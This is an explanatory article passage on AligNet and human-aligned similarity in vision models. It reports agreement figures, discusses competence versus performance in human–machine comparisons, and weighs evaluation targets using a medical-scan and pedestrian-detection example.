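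To test the result, the researchers collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgments from 473 participants (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, preprint). They measured human agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the others. Guessing would match the majority a third of the time.

| Images in each set | Networks before AligNet | Networks after AligNet | Agreement between people |
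|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Same category, with subtle differences | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Sets that test category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Some networks scored above human agreement, but this doesn't make them more humanlike than people, because the researchers compared each network with the majority answer. If 60% of people choose the chair as the odd one out, each person matches the majority about 60% of the time on average, while a network that always chooses the chair matches it every time.

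The networks' uncertainty also became more humanlike. For broadly different categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

These results bear on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks trained in different ways converge on a shared model of reality. Kamao and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people and networks agree more on high-level features than on low-level ones. But before AligNet, the networks differed considerably in how they organised images, and some barely beat chance on the broadest categories, so convergence had evidently not gone far enough to give them people's broad categories.

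AligNet also improved accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong. Accuracy rose too when the test photographs showed different subtypes of a category from those used in training. Neither test used photographs altered to attack the networks, so these gains don't show that AligNet protects against adversarial perturbations.

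A single map of similarity also can't change with the task. In Nosofsky's experiments, what people found alike depended on whether they were sorting by size or by angle. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context and that judgments may differ between individuals and cultures. They also note that human judgment has flaws and contradictions, so perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable.

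### The facts

A driver who glances at a sign and confuses an 8 with a 3 still knows how the two digits differ. Cognitive scientists call this kind of knowledge *competence* and observable behaviour *performance*. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies it to machines, asking when their strange failures reflect a deep difference from people and when only a superficial one.

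The distinction supports judging models by the facts. If the driver's error came from a short glance and poor peripheral vision, copying it would not improve a model. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* points out that a pedestrian detector doesn't tire as a person does. But the detector can't read street signs unless trained to, whereas a driver looking for pedestrians draws on wider knowledge of how they look and behave.

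Machines may not need the same mechanisms as humans. A case study in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some visual reasoning might not require feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones, although vision scientists have proposed that it does.

Models already outperform people on some tests, and Veerabadran and colleagues note that machines are now more robust than people to some kinds of noise. Noisy Student, for example, named distorted images more accurately than people who saw them for 200 milliseconds, although its errors resembled theirs less than most other models' errors did. A manufacturer would probably prefer higher accuracy to more humanlike errors.

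Using facts also avoids comparing machines with an idealised person, a bias Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have been much less sceptical about how they select and score human performance than about machine performance. For example, a claim that models lack "human-level" robustness may assume that no perturbation can sway a person.

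However, facts aren't always available, and an image may not contain enough evidence to establish them. A model can also reach the right answer for a reason that later fails. For example, the digit classifiers may rely on the number of bright pixels to recognise an 8. Someone supervising a model has a chance to notice this problem if the model relies on features that people can see. Otherwise, they may have to wait for it to make mistakes.

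### A scan reader and a car

Suppose a model reads a medical scan with a faint spot that a specialist in a hurry overlooks but would find with more time. A later biopsy shows that the spot is cancer. Suppose also that a car's camera records a pedestrian whom the driver can't see while looking at the centre console. The table shows what each target would require in these two cases.

| Target | Faint spot on the scan | Pedestrian near the car |
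|---|---|---|
| Unhurried person's label | Report it | Detect the pedestrian |
| People with the same limits | Miss it, as the hurried specialist did | Miss the pedestrian |
| Whole pattern of answers | Find it as often as specialists do, at each reading speed | Detect or miss the pedestrian depending on where the driver looks |
| Similarity at several levels | Treat it as more like other tumours than like harmless marks | Treat the pedestrian as more like a cyclist than a lamp post |
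| Facts | Report it | Detect the pedestrian |

The similarity target doesn't determine what either system should do. It could help the scan reader recognise an unusual tumour, but someone would still have to decide how suspicious a spot must be before the model reports it.

For some changes, all five targets require the same response from a model. If a scan becomes brighter by too little for anyone to see, specialists' answers don't change at any reading speed, the spot remains just as similar to other tumours, and the patient's health is unaffected. The model should therefore keep its answer. If a large tumour appears in plain view, or a pedestrian steps out in front of a driver who is watching the road, every target requires the model to respond.

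The unhurried person's answers match the facts in the table, but the two can differ. Specialists with plenty of time might all call a scan clear when another test later shows that the patient had cancer. If the scan contained a faint pattern that reliably indicates cancer, a model that used it would be right according to the facts but wrong according to the specialists' label. Judging the model by the facts is better for the patient if the pattern also holds at other hospitals and with other scanners, which the model's designers would need to check.

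Human limits are still worth modelling when the task is to predict what a person will miss. A car could use one model to detect a pedestrian and another to estimate whether the driver has seen them, then sound a warning if the driver probably hasn't. The second model should match the driver's limits, because otherwise it would count pedestrians the driver had missed as seen, and the car wouldn't sound the warning. Software that reads medical scans could highlight the spots a hurried specialist is most likely to overlook.
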